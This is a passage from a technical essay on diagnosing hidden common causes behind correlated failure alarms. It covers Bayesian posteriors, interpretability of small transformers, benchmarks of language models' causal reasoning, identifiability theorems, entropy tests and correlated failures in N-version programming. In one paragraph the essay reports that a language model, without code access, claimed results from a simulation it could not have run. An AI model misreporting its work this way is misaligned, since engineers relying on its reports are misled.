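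In experiments on explaining away, people who learn about an alternative cause usually lower their belief in the first one, but by less than Bayes' rule requires, according to the review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026). In one such experiment, by Morris and Larrick in 1995, subjects read an essay supporting Fidel Castro and learned of two possible reasons why someone might have written it. This error seems more common when people read the probabilities in a description, as an engineer does with a written table of alarm rates, than when they learn them from experience.

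### What the calculation assumes

The posterior of 0.94 is reliable only if the rates used to calculate it are accurate. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.10 instead of 0.05, three alarms and one silent task would give a posterior of 0.66. The alarm rate on fault days is harder to estimate, because the fault is present only about seven days a year and the engineers may not recognise all of them. If they confirmed the fault only on days with three or more alarms, they would estimate that each alarm fires 82% of the time when the fault is present, instead of the true 60%. They would then put too much weight on silence, and two alarms would give them a posterior of 0.17 instead of 0.34.

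Multiplying the likelihood ratios also assumes that the alarms are independent of one another, given whether the fault is present. Suppose the coding and tool-use alarms both fire because they count the same compile error. Together they provide only as much evidence as one alarm. If the translation and medical alarms don't fire, the correct posterior is 0.04, but an engineer who treats the coding and tool-use alarms as separate evidence will get 0.34.

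Dependence between tasks on fault days also matters. In the earlier case, a fault hits the whole test run 60% of the time and otherwise misses it, leaving only the usual false alarms. If two tasks raise alarms and two stay silent, the fault did not reach the run. It may still be present elsewhere, but the probability that it is present drops to 0.008.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the fault is the only possible common cause of the alarms. If there is another, such as the unusually hard questions, several simultaneous alarms are more likely without the fault, and the calculated posterior for the fault is too high.

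### The same inference inside small transformers

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies neural networks small enough to examine in detail, to test whether they can learn this kind of inference just by predicting the next symbol.

Their data consist of triplets of symbols. Each triplet is generated by a small causal network with a parent, which is + or − with equal probability, and two children, each of which matches the parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the triplet's context. Each of the three contexts has its own six symbols, one for each value of each variable. The researchers shuffled every triplet so that a symbol's position does not indicate its role.

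When both children come before the parent, the parent can be predicted with the same arithmetic as in the example of the monitor's four alarms. The prior log-odds that the parent is + are zero. A + child adds ln(p / (1 − p)) and a − child subtracts it, where p is the probability that a child matches its parent. With p = 0.8, this amount is 1.386. If both children are +, the odds that the parent is + are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the children disagree, the probability stays at 0.50.

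Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 4,051 parameters each. For each network, they held out one of three contexts, with 15 networks per context. Whenever both children preceded the parent in the held-out context, they removed the parent from the training objective and from what the network could attend to. They therefore trained each network to infer a parent from two children only in the other two contexts.

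On the held-out cases, the networks' error was about ten times their overall error, but far below a random baseline's. The networks also reproduced the independences in the graph. Swapping the two observed symbols made little difference, and once the parent had appeared, changing one child's value barely affected the prediction for the other. However, the researchers kept the version of each network whose predictions on validation data came closest to exact Bayesian inference, which favours this result.

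Mohammadpour and Franke then looked for the calculation inside the networks. A transformer combines information from different symbols through an operation called attention, which here took a roughly equal average of the two symbols' representations. In the resulting internal state, + children push along one direction, which they call the belief coordinate, and − children push the opposite way. Children that disagree cancel out, but because attention averages instead of adding, two children that agree produce the same state as one child alone. The coordinate therefore records which way the evidence points but not how much there is.

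The network accounts for the amount of evidence at a later step, just before its output, when it divides its whole internal state by the state's size. Another part of the state identifies which variables have appeared, and it shrinks when attention averages two of them. The state is therefore smaller after two children than after one, so the division magnifies the belief coordinate more and raises the log-odds. In the held-out context, the log-odds were correct after one child but less than twice as large after two agreeing children, because the state shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts.

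Researchers can often read information from a network's internal state that the network does not use. To rule this out, Mohammadpour and Franke intervened on the belief coordinate, pushing it up or down by set amounts just after attention. They checked the predictions for both the parent and the remaining child, which Bayes' rule ties together:

P(child +) − P(child −) = (2p − 1) × [P(parent +) − P(parent −)]

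With p = 0.8, for example, an intervention that raises the probability of a + parent to 0.90 should raise the probability of a + child to 0.74. The predictions followed this relation across the full range of interventions, most closely in the context with p = 0.9. After one child, a one-unit intervention moved the parent's log-odds by slightly less than the correct amount. After two children, the same intervention had a larger effect, consistent with the division step. The matching changes in the parent and child predictions are much stronger evidence than accurate predictions alone, because a network that had memorised separate answers for the two would not be expected to change both together.

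### Causes in the model and causes behind the data

The interventions show that the belief coordinate causes the predictions. Mohammadpour and Franke call this within-model causality and distinguish it from behind-data causality, which concerns the process that produced the data. In some earlier experiments, each symbol depended on another at a fixed earlier position, so a network that attended to that position matched the structure of the data by design. Shuffling the triplets keeps the two kinds of causality separate.

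The experiment doesn't show that the networks represent the parent as a cause. A causal chain from one child through the parent to the other would produce the same data, so no network could learn the difference, a limit the paper acknowledges. The networks learned that the parent carries all the information one child gives about the other. That is enough for prediction, but an engineer who wants to know whether repairing the servers will stop the failures needs to know the direction of causation.

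The networks also had an advantage over the monitor, because most of their training triplets included the parent as either an input or the prediction target. They could therefore learn directly how the parent relates to its children, whereas the monitor gets no data on whether the serving fault is present. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest, as a next step, studying causes that never appear in the data, and write that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

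### Language models on hidden causes

Large language models do best when the question supplies every probability. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins. A protein's family determines the distribution of several hidden attributes, which experiments measure, so the family is a hidden common cause of the measurements. The prompt included the prior and all the distributions, and models had to calculate the posterior over the families. In one example, the correct probability of the leading family after one measurement was 0.967. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 when it had to respond immediately, and 0.967 when it could reason first. Over 40 runs, models without reasoning ended up giving the right family a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculation did, while the best reasoning model matched the calculation.

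A harder version of the task had no exact formula. Without access to code, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it could not have run, and gave 85% to a family whose correct probability was 26%. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and answered 27%. When the researchers removed the tool and told it not to simulate, it gave zero probability to two families with correct probabilities of 16% and 26%. This is a serious error because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

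Other studies describe the causes without numbers. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models 11 questions that 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier study. Each question described two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society. The researchers measured explaining away as the probability of one cause, given the effect, when the other cause is absent, minus its probability when the other is present. For the monitor's coding alarm alone, this difference is 0.43, because the fault has a probability of 0.45 if the coding test is sound and 0.02 if it is corrupt.

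The undergraduates scored about 0.1, and most of the models scored well above that. Adding irrelevant text made many models explain away less, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored the effect. The questions gave no base rates or strengths, so they had no single correct answer, and a higher score is not necessarily better.

Ability varies a lot between models. An earlier study of four models, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), found the strongest explaining away in GPT-4o and none in GPT-3.5 or Gemini-Pro. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) fitted a noisy-OR network to human and model answers and used it to predict held-out answers. The predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in the human answers and up to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a close fit means the answers are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong.

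A more worrying result for fault-finding is that most models tested by Dettki and colleagues treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and gave little weight to a background rate, the chance that the effect occurs without any of those causes. People left more room for other influences. In the running example, a single alarm considered on its own gives the serving fault a posterior of only 0.20, but with a background rate of zero it would make the fault certain. The prompts did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the models may have assumed there were none. But an engineer who lists two suspected causes and asks a language model which is responsible also leaves this unspecified.

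In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models find the hidden cause themselves. Each model designs a drone and can test 200 of them in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers then try on 1,000 drones. In one family of scenarios, an unobserved mission zone determines both the altitude at which drones fly and the electromagnetic interference that destroys them, so altitude correlates with losses without causing them. In another family, weather damages antennas, but a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy. The models see damage only on the drones that return, most of which have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna therefore seems sensible, but it increases losses by exposing more drones to the enemy.

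Among 30 models tested across 14 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, at 68.0%. The best possible designs reach 78–85%, and submitting the initial design unchanged gives 49.0%. Written reports earned credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. The language models that graded the reports agreed only moderately on this credit, but the designs also suggest that causal reasoning was rare. In about 10% of the antenna sessions, the model found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one.

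More reasoning did not help in this game. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal setting and 65.4% at its highest. In the protein task, where Filbry and colleagues supplied all the hypotheses and probabilities, reasoning closed most of the gap. The difference suggests that models now have more trouble working out which hidden causes to consider than doing the arithmetic. All 30 models in the drone game are older than the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the size of the shortfall may be out of date.

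### A system's own failures

Diagnosing its own failures is harder for a deployed language model than any of these tests. The model has to notice the failures, think of possible sources and estimate rates from incomplete records. The source may also lie in its own computations, to which the model has limited access. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a model can contain and even use information about its errors without having that information available when it assesses itself. The paper cites an experiment in which Lindsey (2025) inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about those states. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

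The belief coordinate in the small transformers shaped their predictions, but the networks had no way to report it, and Mohammadpour and Franke had to examine the networks' internals to find it. A network could therefore weigh evidence about a hidden cause correctly and still give no useful answer when an engineer asks what went wrong.

Fluency is not good evidence that a model's explanation is accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age and asked them to explain their mistakes. One model referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other. It described the bias most fluently but was also the most subject to it. Further questioning may not settle whether an explanation is accurate, because an invented answer, a sincere but second-hand self-description and a consistent misreport can all produce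 the same transcript (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026).

Engineers can test the candidate sources directly instead of relying on the model's account. *CARE* (2026) describes a procedure for customer-service agents that, where possible, replays a confirmed failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If the replays cannot isolate one cause, the procedure records the cause as multiple or unknown. This prevents engineers from retraining a model to work around a broken tool. In the monitor's calculation, the "unknown" label amounts to keeping some probability on unlisted causes.

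## Telling one source from several

The posterior calculations relied on numbers that an engineer rarely has: how often the serving fault occurs, how often it sets off each alarm, and how many faults there are. Suppose she has only the alarm records, but enough of them that sampling error is negligible. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed variables, together with the stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) point out in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the question of identifiability comes before any statistics. If a rate could still take more than one value when the distribution is known exactly, collecting more data cannot determine it.

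### Two alarms are too few

The joint distribution of two alarms has four probabilities that add up to 1, so only three are free. A source that is either present or absent involves five unknowns, which three equations cannot determine: how often the source is present, and the probability of each alarm with and without it. *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, by Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó, shows that, within certain limits, one can freely choose the probabilities of the two alarms when the source is present, and this choice determines the other three unknowns.

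In the running example, the coding and translation alarms each fire on 6.1% of days and fire together on 0.97%. Their formulas give many faults that would produce exactly these records, including the following three:

| Days with the fault | Probability of each alarm with the fault | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 1.00 | 0.055 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 38.6% | 0.158 | 0 |

The first row describes a fault that occurs two or three times a year and always sets off both alarms. The second describes the true fault. The third describes a fault that is present on more than a third of all days and causes every alarm. The engineer could not work out which of these faults she has from data on these two alarms alone, however much she collected.

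Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *The most likely common cause*, propose a way to choose among the possible common causes. They assume that a common cause exists and has a known number of states, and pick roughly the one that leaves the most uncertainty about whatever the data do not determine. For two geysers that spout together 10% of the time and each spout alone 1% of the time, they get a cause that is present 11.3% of the time and makes each geyser spout with probability 0.94. This is a reasonable default, but the other candidates fit the data equally well.

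### A third alarm

Three alarms have a joint distribution with seven free numbers, and a source that is present or absent now has seven unknowns. Equal counts don't guarantee a unique solution, but here one can solve the equations directly. Let q be the probability that the fault is present, and let dᵢ be the amount by which it raises the probability of alarm i. The covariance of two alarms is q(1 − q)dᵢdⱼ, as in the formula for Reichenbach's common cause. Now take each alarm's deviation from its own average, multiply the three deviations for each day, and call the average of these products T. It equals q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)d₁d₂d₃. Squaring T and dividing by the three covariances removes every dᵢ:

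T² / (cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ × cov₂₃) = (1 − 2q)² / [q(1 − q)]

For any three of the monitor's alarms, T is 0.00313 and each covariance is 0.00593, so the left side is 47.0. Two values of q satisfy the equation, 0.02 and 0.98, but they describe the same situation with the labels "faulty" and "healthy" swapped. Taking q = 0.02, the engineer can calculate the rest of the model's parameters without observing the fault: each dᵢ is 0.55, and the overall alarm rate of 6.1% then gives alarm rates of 0.60 when the fault is present and 0.05 when it is absent.

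Allman and colleagues derive this result and many others from Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. The result holds "generically", which means for all values of the rates except a set that randomly chosen rates have zero probability of falling in. One such exception is an alarm whose firing does not depend on the fault. Its covariances with the other two alarms are zero, so the formula divides by zero and the engineer has only two useful alarms. An alarm that responds only slightly to the fault is almost as bad, because small errors in the covariances then produce large errors in q. Rare faults cause a similar problem. In one year, three given alarms fire together on only 1.6 days on average, so an estimate of T would depend on one or two days.

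Observing one alarm over several days can substitute for having several alarms. Suppose the fault tends to persist from one day to the next, and its chance of starting or ending depends only on whether it is present today. The coding alarms of yesterday, today and tomorrow are then independent given today's state, so they serve as three indicators of one source. The theorem by Allman and colleagues on such processes implies that the distribution of a single alarm over three consecutive days generically determines all the rates. This works only if false alarms do not also persist, because a badly written coding test that stays in use for a week would look like a week-long fault.

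### Sources with more than two states

A source can also have three states, with its fault absent, mild or severe. Four alarms are not enough to determine the rates in this case, even though their distribution has 15 free numbers and the model has only 14 unknowns. The statistician Leo Goodman found that the distributions this model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of rates give the same records.

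For a source with r states, Allman and colleagues prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no alarms are generically sufficient, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three alarms for two states and five for three or four states. The proof sorts the alarms into three batches and treats each batch as a single variable with many values, so that Kruskal's theorem applies. Two separate faults, each present or absent, amount to a source with four states, so the monitor would need a fifth task for Allman and colleagues' theorem to apply.

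All these results assume that the number of states is known, and Allman and colleagues say that they do not consider how to find it. The engineer can therefore use the theorem to find the rates of a two-state fault if it is the only fault, but to learn whether it is, she needs a test that the one-fault model could fail.

### Tetrad constraints

Four indicators make such a test possible. The joint distribution of four yes-or-no alarms is described by 15 independent probabilities, but a model with one two-state fault has only nine parameters, so it cannot fit most distributions. The best-known conditions that a single source must satisfy are easiest to see with continuous scores, such as the daily drop in accuracy on each task. They date from the early twentieth century, when the psychologist Charles Spearman used them to argue for a single factor behind different mental abilities.

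Suppose one factor F affects all four scores:

Xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

Here λᵢ, called a loading, measures how strongly F affects score i, and eᵢ collects the other influences on that score. If F has variance 1 and the other influences are independent of F and of one another, the covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ is λᵢλⱼ. Any product of two covariances that uses each score once must then equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, which gives the tetrad constraints:

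cov₁₂ × cov₃₄ = cov₁₃ × cov₂₄ = cov₁₄ × cov₂₃

For example, suppose coding, translation, tool use and medical questions have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and every score is scaled to have variance 1, so that covariances are correlations. Coding then has a correlation of 0.72 with translation, 0.63 with tool use and 0.54 with medical questions. Translation has a correlation of 0.56 with tool use and 0.48 with medical questions, and tool use has a correlation of 0.42 with medical questions. The three products, 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, all equal 0.3024.

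Now suppose that one fault affects coding and tool use and another affects translation and medical questions. All loadings are 0.8, and the faults have a correlation of 0.5 because heavy traffic makes both worse. The correlation is 0.64 between two scores that share a fault and 0.32 between two that do not. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs that share a fault gives 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, while each of the other two ways of pairing the tasks gives 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.10. One factor would make all three products equal, so it cannot produce these scores, and the larger product shows which tasks share a fault. An engineer who looked at the correlations one at a time could easily suspect a single source, because all six are positive.

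The constraints also hold for yes-or-no alarms with one two-state fault, because their covariances have the same product form. However, passing the test does not prove that there is only one source. If unusually hard questions raise all four alarm rates equally, as the serving fault does, all six covariances are equal and every constraint holds even though there are two sources. A single source can also fail the test. For example, a server bug might disturb coding and tool use in one state and translation and medical questions in another. In real records the products also differ by chance, so the engineer has to check whether they differ by more than sampling error.

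### When dependence requires a shared ancestor

The tests so far assume something about the source, such as that it has two states or a linear effect. Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, prove a theorem that assumes neither. The theorem uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities p of a variable's values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an alarm that fires on 6.1% of days has an entropy of 0.331 bits. The joint entropy of several variables is the same sum over all combinations of their values. It equals the sum of the separate entropies if the variables are independent and is smaller otherwise.

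An ancestor of a variable is any variable from which a chain of arrows leads to it, and each variable also counts as its own ancestor. Take n variables and a whole number c smaller than n. If

H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) > c × H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

then more than c of the variables have an ancestor in common. This is true in every causal Bayesian network that could have produced the data, whatever hidden variables it contains. Roughly, if each independent source of randomness reached at most c of the variables, the separate entropies would count each piece of randomness at most c times, and their sum could not exceed c times the total. With c = 1, the theorem reduces to Reichenbach's principle that dependent variables have some causal connection.

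Three alarms that always fire together are the clearest case. Each has an entropy of 0.331 bits, and so do all three jointly, because the state of any one determines the other two. The individual entropies sum to 0.994 bits, more than twice the joint entropy, so all three alarms must share an ancestor. Three separate faults, each affecting a different pair of alarms, could not have produced this pattern. Steudel and Ay also give a minimum for the entropy of the shared ancestors, which here is the full joint entropy of 0.331 bits.

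Three alarms from the running example have the same separate entropies, but their joint entropy is 0.977 bits. Their separate entropies sum to 0.994 bits, and the sum would have to exceed 1.954 bits to show that all three share an ancestor. The theorem implies only that at least two of the alarms are connected, even though one fault causes all three. Steudel and Ay stress that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. A rare fault that triggers each alarm only 60% of the time, among many false alarms, creates far too little dependence to meet it.

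Fritz (2012), in *Beyond Bell's Theorem*, found a sharper condition for exactly three variables. They must share an ancestor if

H(A) + H(B) + H(C) > H(A, B) + H(A, C)

The right-hand side of Fritz's condition is never more than twice the joint entropy, so his condition detects every case that Steudel and Ay's does and some others. Suppose a fault is present on half of all days, and each of three alarms is wrong about it 5% of the time. The alarms' separate entropies sum to 3 bits. This is less than twice the joint entropy, 3.63 bits, so Steudel and Ay's condition is not met. But it is more than the right-hand side of Fritz's, 2.91 bits, so his condition shows that the alarms share an ancestor. In the running example, the separate entropies sum to 0.99 bits and the right-hand side is 1.31 bits, so his condition is not met either. Fritz did not know how to extend it to more than three variables.

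Several alarms can depend strongly on one another without all sharing a source. Suppose there are three alarms and three hidden coins. Each coin feeds a different pair of alarms, and an alarm fires when its two coins differ. The number of alarms that fire is then always zero or two, so any two alarms determine the third, although no coin reaches all three. Steudel and Ay found this somewhat surprising. Such a pattern is unlikely among real alarms, but it shows that a rule linking all the alarms does not establish that they share one source.

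The theorem can provide evidence for a shared ancestor but cannot rule one out, because adding a hidden variable with arrows to every alarm never contradicts the data, since its influence may be zero. To conclude that there are several sources and no common one, the engineer needs an additional assumption, such as faithfulness or a preference for simpler networks. The shared ancestor may also be one of the alarms, if that alarm influences the others directly.

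Steudel and Ay also prove a version for single events, which have no probabilities to estimate. It replaces the entropy of a variable with the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. That length can't be computed in general, so they suggest using the size of a compressed file instead. Suppose three error logs compress to 100 kilobytes each but to only 120 kilobytes together. The separate sizes add up to 300 kilobytes, which is more than twice 120, so all three logs should share a common ancestor. That ancestor may just be a shared logging format, so an engineer should strip out the standard text before comparing the files.

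### One cause for each correlation, or one for all

Whether mathematics alone can rule out a single source for two correlations depends on how many states the source is allowed to have. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó proved that one can always add formal common causes, but their theorem provides a separate cause for each correlation. A joint common cause must meet Reichenbach's four conditions for several correlations at once, which is a much stronger demand. *Common-causes are not common common-causes* (2001), by the same three philosophers, shows that some pairs of correlations have no joint common cause, however much one enlarges the set of events.

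One can see why from the range of faults that fit the coding and translation alarms. The fault had to be present on at least 0.67% and at most 38.6% of days. In general, their formulas imply that the probability of a two-state common cause of A and B lies between these limits:

[P(A, B) − P(A) P(B)] / P(neither) ≤ P(C) ≤ P(A) P(B) / P(A, B)

A stronger correlation between two alarms narrows the range of possible frequencies for their common cause. Suppose the coding and translation alarms each fire on 2% of days and fire together on 1.8%. Their cause must be present on 1.8% to 2.2% of days. If the tool-use and medical alarms each fire on 10% of days and together on 9%, their cause must be present on 9.0% to 11.1% of days. The ranges do not overlap, so no single fault that is either present or absent can explain both correlations.

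A single source with enough states can always account for all the correlations. Hofer-Szabó, in *EPR correlations, Bell inequalities and common cause systems*, notes that without a limit on the number of states, finding one joint cause for several correlations is no harder than finding a separate cause for each. A variable that records which alarms fired would qualify, because knowing its value leaves nothing about the alarms uncertain, but he calls such a cause trivial.

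The distinction between one shared cause and several separate causes matters in physics because the usual proofs that no common cause explains quantum correlations assume a single cause shared by all of them. An engineer's records may likewise fit either one server bug with several states or several bugs with two states each. She has good reason to treat two sets of alarms as having one source if a single repair stops both, and two sources if each set needs its own repair.

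### Simple hidden causes

Another way to limit the possibilities is to assume that the source is simple. *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* (Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2018) uses this assumption to test whether a hidden cause alone explains a correlation between two variables or whether one also influences the other directly.

Suppose the monitor records five types of coding result and five types of translation result, and arranges their joint probabilities in a five-by-five table. If a hidden fault with two states explains all of the correlation between them, the table is a weighted sum of two tables, one for each state, each with proportional rows. The rank of a table is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a combination of the others, and a sum of two such tables has a rank of at most two. Direct influence from coding to translation would normally raise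 the rank to five. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that if direct influence is present and the probabilities are drawn at random, there is zero probability that a hidden cause with fewer states than either variable could account for the table on its own.

This theorem does not help with two yes-or-no alarms, because a source with fewer than two states never varies. Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore also measure simplicity by entropy. The common entropy of A and B is the smallest entropy that a variable can have while screening off A from B. They propose attributing the correlation to a hidden cause if the common entropy is low and to direct influence if it is high. They conjecture, but do not prove, that direct influence nearly always makes the common entropy high, close to the smaller of the entropies of A and B.

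The algorithm for estimating common entropy minimises the dependence left between A and B after accounting for the hidden cause, plus a penalty proportional to that cause's entropy. It worked well on simulated data. On a standard dataset about adults, it recovered almost the same links between variables as an established method, but only with a "carefully chosen" entropy threshold. Agreement with another method after such tuning is weak evidence that the links are causal.

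The running example shows two problems with using low entropy as a guide. First, the lowest-entropy two-state fault that fits the coding and translation alarms is present on 0.67% of days and always triggers both. Its entropy is 0.058 bits, compared with 0.141 for the true fault. An engineer who trusted this result would expect the fault on about two days a year instead of seven, and would wrongly conclude that the servers were sound whenever the coding alarm was silent. Second, as Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan point out, weakly correlated variables always have low common entropy. If coding failures directly caused a few translation failures and produced the same weak correlation, the test would still indicate a hidden cause.

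Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan object to the assumption that a common cause has low entropy. For yes-or-no variables, minimising entropy always sets some probabilities to exactly zero, so one state of the cause prevents or guarantees an effect while the other leaves the effect uncertain. They consider this mixture unrealistic unless prior information supports it. Real common causes can also have high entropy. Server traffic, for example, varies continuously but may still be the only reason two tasks fail together. The test could then mistake its effect for direct influence between the tasks.

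### Letting the number of sources grow

One can put a prior on the number of sources instead of fixing it in advance. Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv did this in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), a paper on animal learning. A rat that has learned to fear a tone followed by a shock in one box gradually stops fearing it if the tone comes without shocks in another box. Back in the first box, the rat is often afraid again, so the second phase did not simply erase what it had learned. In their model, which puts no upper limit on the number of causes, the rat attributes the two phases to different latent causes and infers the first cause again when it returns to the first box. Young rats and rats with damage to the hippocampus do not show this dependence on the box. Gershman, Blei and Niv attribute this to a limited capacity to infer new causes.

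The prior in this model is the Chinese restaurant process, after an imaginary restaurant where each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. For an engineer, the customers are incidents and the tables are sources. If she has already seen n incidents, of which nₖ came from source k, the prior for the next one is

P(source k) = nₖ / (n + α)

P(new source) = α / (n + α)

A source that has caused many incidents is therefore likely to cause the next one. The number α controls how readily the model adds sources. For 100 incidents, the expected number of sources before any alarm patterns are observed is about 1.5 if α is 0.1, about 5 if α is 1, and about 24 if α is 10.

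The posterior combines this prior with how well each grouping explains the alarms. Suppose there have been four incidents. In two of them only the coding and tool-use alarms fired, and in the other two only the translation and medical alarms. Assume that each source sets off each alarm at its own unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Two sources, one for each pattern, then make these records 123 times as probable as one source does, because a single source would have to set off every alarm about half of the time and happen to produce only these two patterns. The prior, however, multiplies the odds of two sources against one by α/6, where α is a number the engineer chooses before seeing the incidents. With α = 1, the posterior favours two sources by about 21 to 1, but with α = 0.01, it favours one source by about 5 to 1.

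With more incidents, the conclusion depends less on α. If each pattern occurs four times instead of twice, the odds are about 29 to 1 in favour of two sources, even with α = 0.01. The engineer can also base α on experience. If her last 50 diagnosed incidents had 20 different sources, a value for which the expected number is only two would be hard to defend.

Even with plenty of data, the model counts distinguishable patterns of alarms, and that count may not match the number of faults. If two bugs set off the same alarms at the same rates, the model has no basis for separating them. Anthropic's users similarly saw three separate faults as one decline. The model can also split one fault into two sources, for instance if an update to the translation test makes that alarm less sensitive halfway through the year. An engineer who knows the date of the update can allow for the change, but she could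 not tell from the alarm records alone whether the fault or the test had changed.

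## Hard inputs and shared training as rival explanations

The posterior calculations for the serving fault left out a rival explanation, that the test questions were unusually hard. Suppose the monitor draws its questions from users' requests, which are unusually hard on 10% of days. Without the fault, each alarm fires with probability 0.40 on hard days and 0.05 on other days. With the fault, each alarm fires with probability 0.60 on any day. The fault is still present on 2% of days, independently of difficulty.

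An engineer who has never heard of hard days could still measure how often each alarm fires when the servers are sound. She would get the correct rate, 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085. If all four alarms then fire and she multiplies the likelihood ratios as before, the odds of a fault come to (1/49) × (0.60 / 0.085)⁴, or about 51 to 1, which is a posterior of 0.98. Her mistake is to treat the alarms as independent on fault-free days. The actual probability of four alarms without the fault is

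0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.40⁴ = 0.00257

This is about 49 times the 0.085⁴ she assumed. The correct odds are (1/49) × 0.60⁴ / 0.00257, or about 1.03, so the posterior is 0.51.

| Alarms | Posterior if alarms were independent | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The error is largest when many alarms fire, which is when an engineer would feel most confident. Each extra task helps only a little, because once several alarms have fired, the main alternative to a fault is a day of hard questions, and each further alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by only 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. If she monitored eight tasks and all eight alarms fired, the posterior probability of a fault would still be only 0.84. Finding out how hard the questions were would help much more. After four alarms, the posterior is 0.998 if the day's questions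 were ordinary and 0.09 if they were hard.

### Difficulty as a common cause

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Several people write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The vote would correct most errors if the versions failed independently, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally do not.

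Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* interprets θ as the difficulty of the input. If one picks two versions independently at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs, weighted by how often users supply them, gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

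If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal the square of the mean difficulty. The excess over this value equals the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs that ever occur are equally difficult.

For example, suppose that 1% of versions fail on each of the easiest 90% of inputs, and 50% of versions fail on each of the other 10%. A version fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs on average. Two versions fail together on 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% of inputs, compared with 0.35% if their failures were independent. The difference, 0.0216, is the variance of θ. When one version fails, the other also fails 43% of the time.

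Voting barely helps in this example. A majority of three versions is wrong on 5.0% of inputs, whereas a majority of three independent versions would be wrong on 1.0%. Adding more versions can't reduce the failure rate below 5%, because the majority is still wrong half the time on hard inputs. If 60% of versions failed on the hard inputs, three versions would be the best number, with a failure rate of 6.5%, and adding more would raise the rate towards 10%. Eckhardt and Lee had raised the possibility of such an optimum.

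The monitor's alarms follow the same formula. On fault-free days, the alarm rate is 0.05 or 0.40 depending on the questions, and its variance is 0.011. Two alarms therefore fire together on 1.8% of fault-free days, instead of the 0.7% expected if they were independent.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the versions share no code and their programmers need not have met. Given an input's difficulty, θ, the versions fail independently of each other. But θ measures difficulty for a particular population of programmers. If they all learned geometry from a textbook with a mistake in it, the inputs affected by that mistake would have a high θ, even if other programmers found them easy. The model shows that variation in difficulty is enough to produce correlated failures, but not whether an input is hard in itself or hard because of what the programmers had in common.

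### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested independence in the 1980s. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before joining the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

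Six programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, independent failures would produce only about 0.0002 such cases in a million tests.

A mistake in the reference program is an unlikely explanation, because six programs agreed with it every time. Difficulty is a better one, since the students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem gave them the most trouble. But they also worked from one specification and could consult the same reference books, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of shared sources.

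### Choosing the same wrong answer

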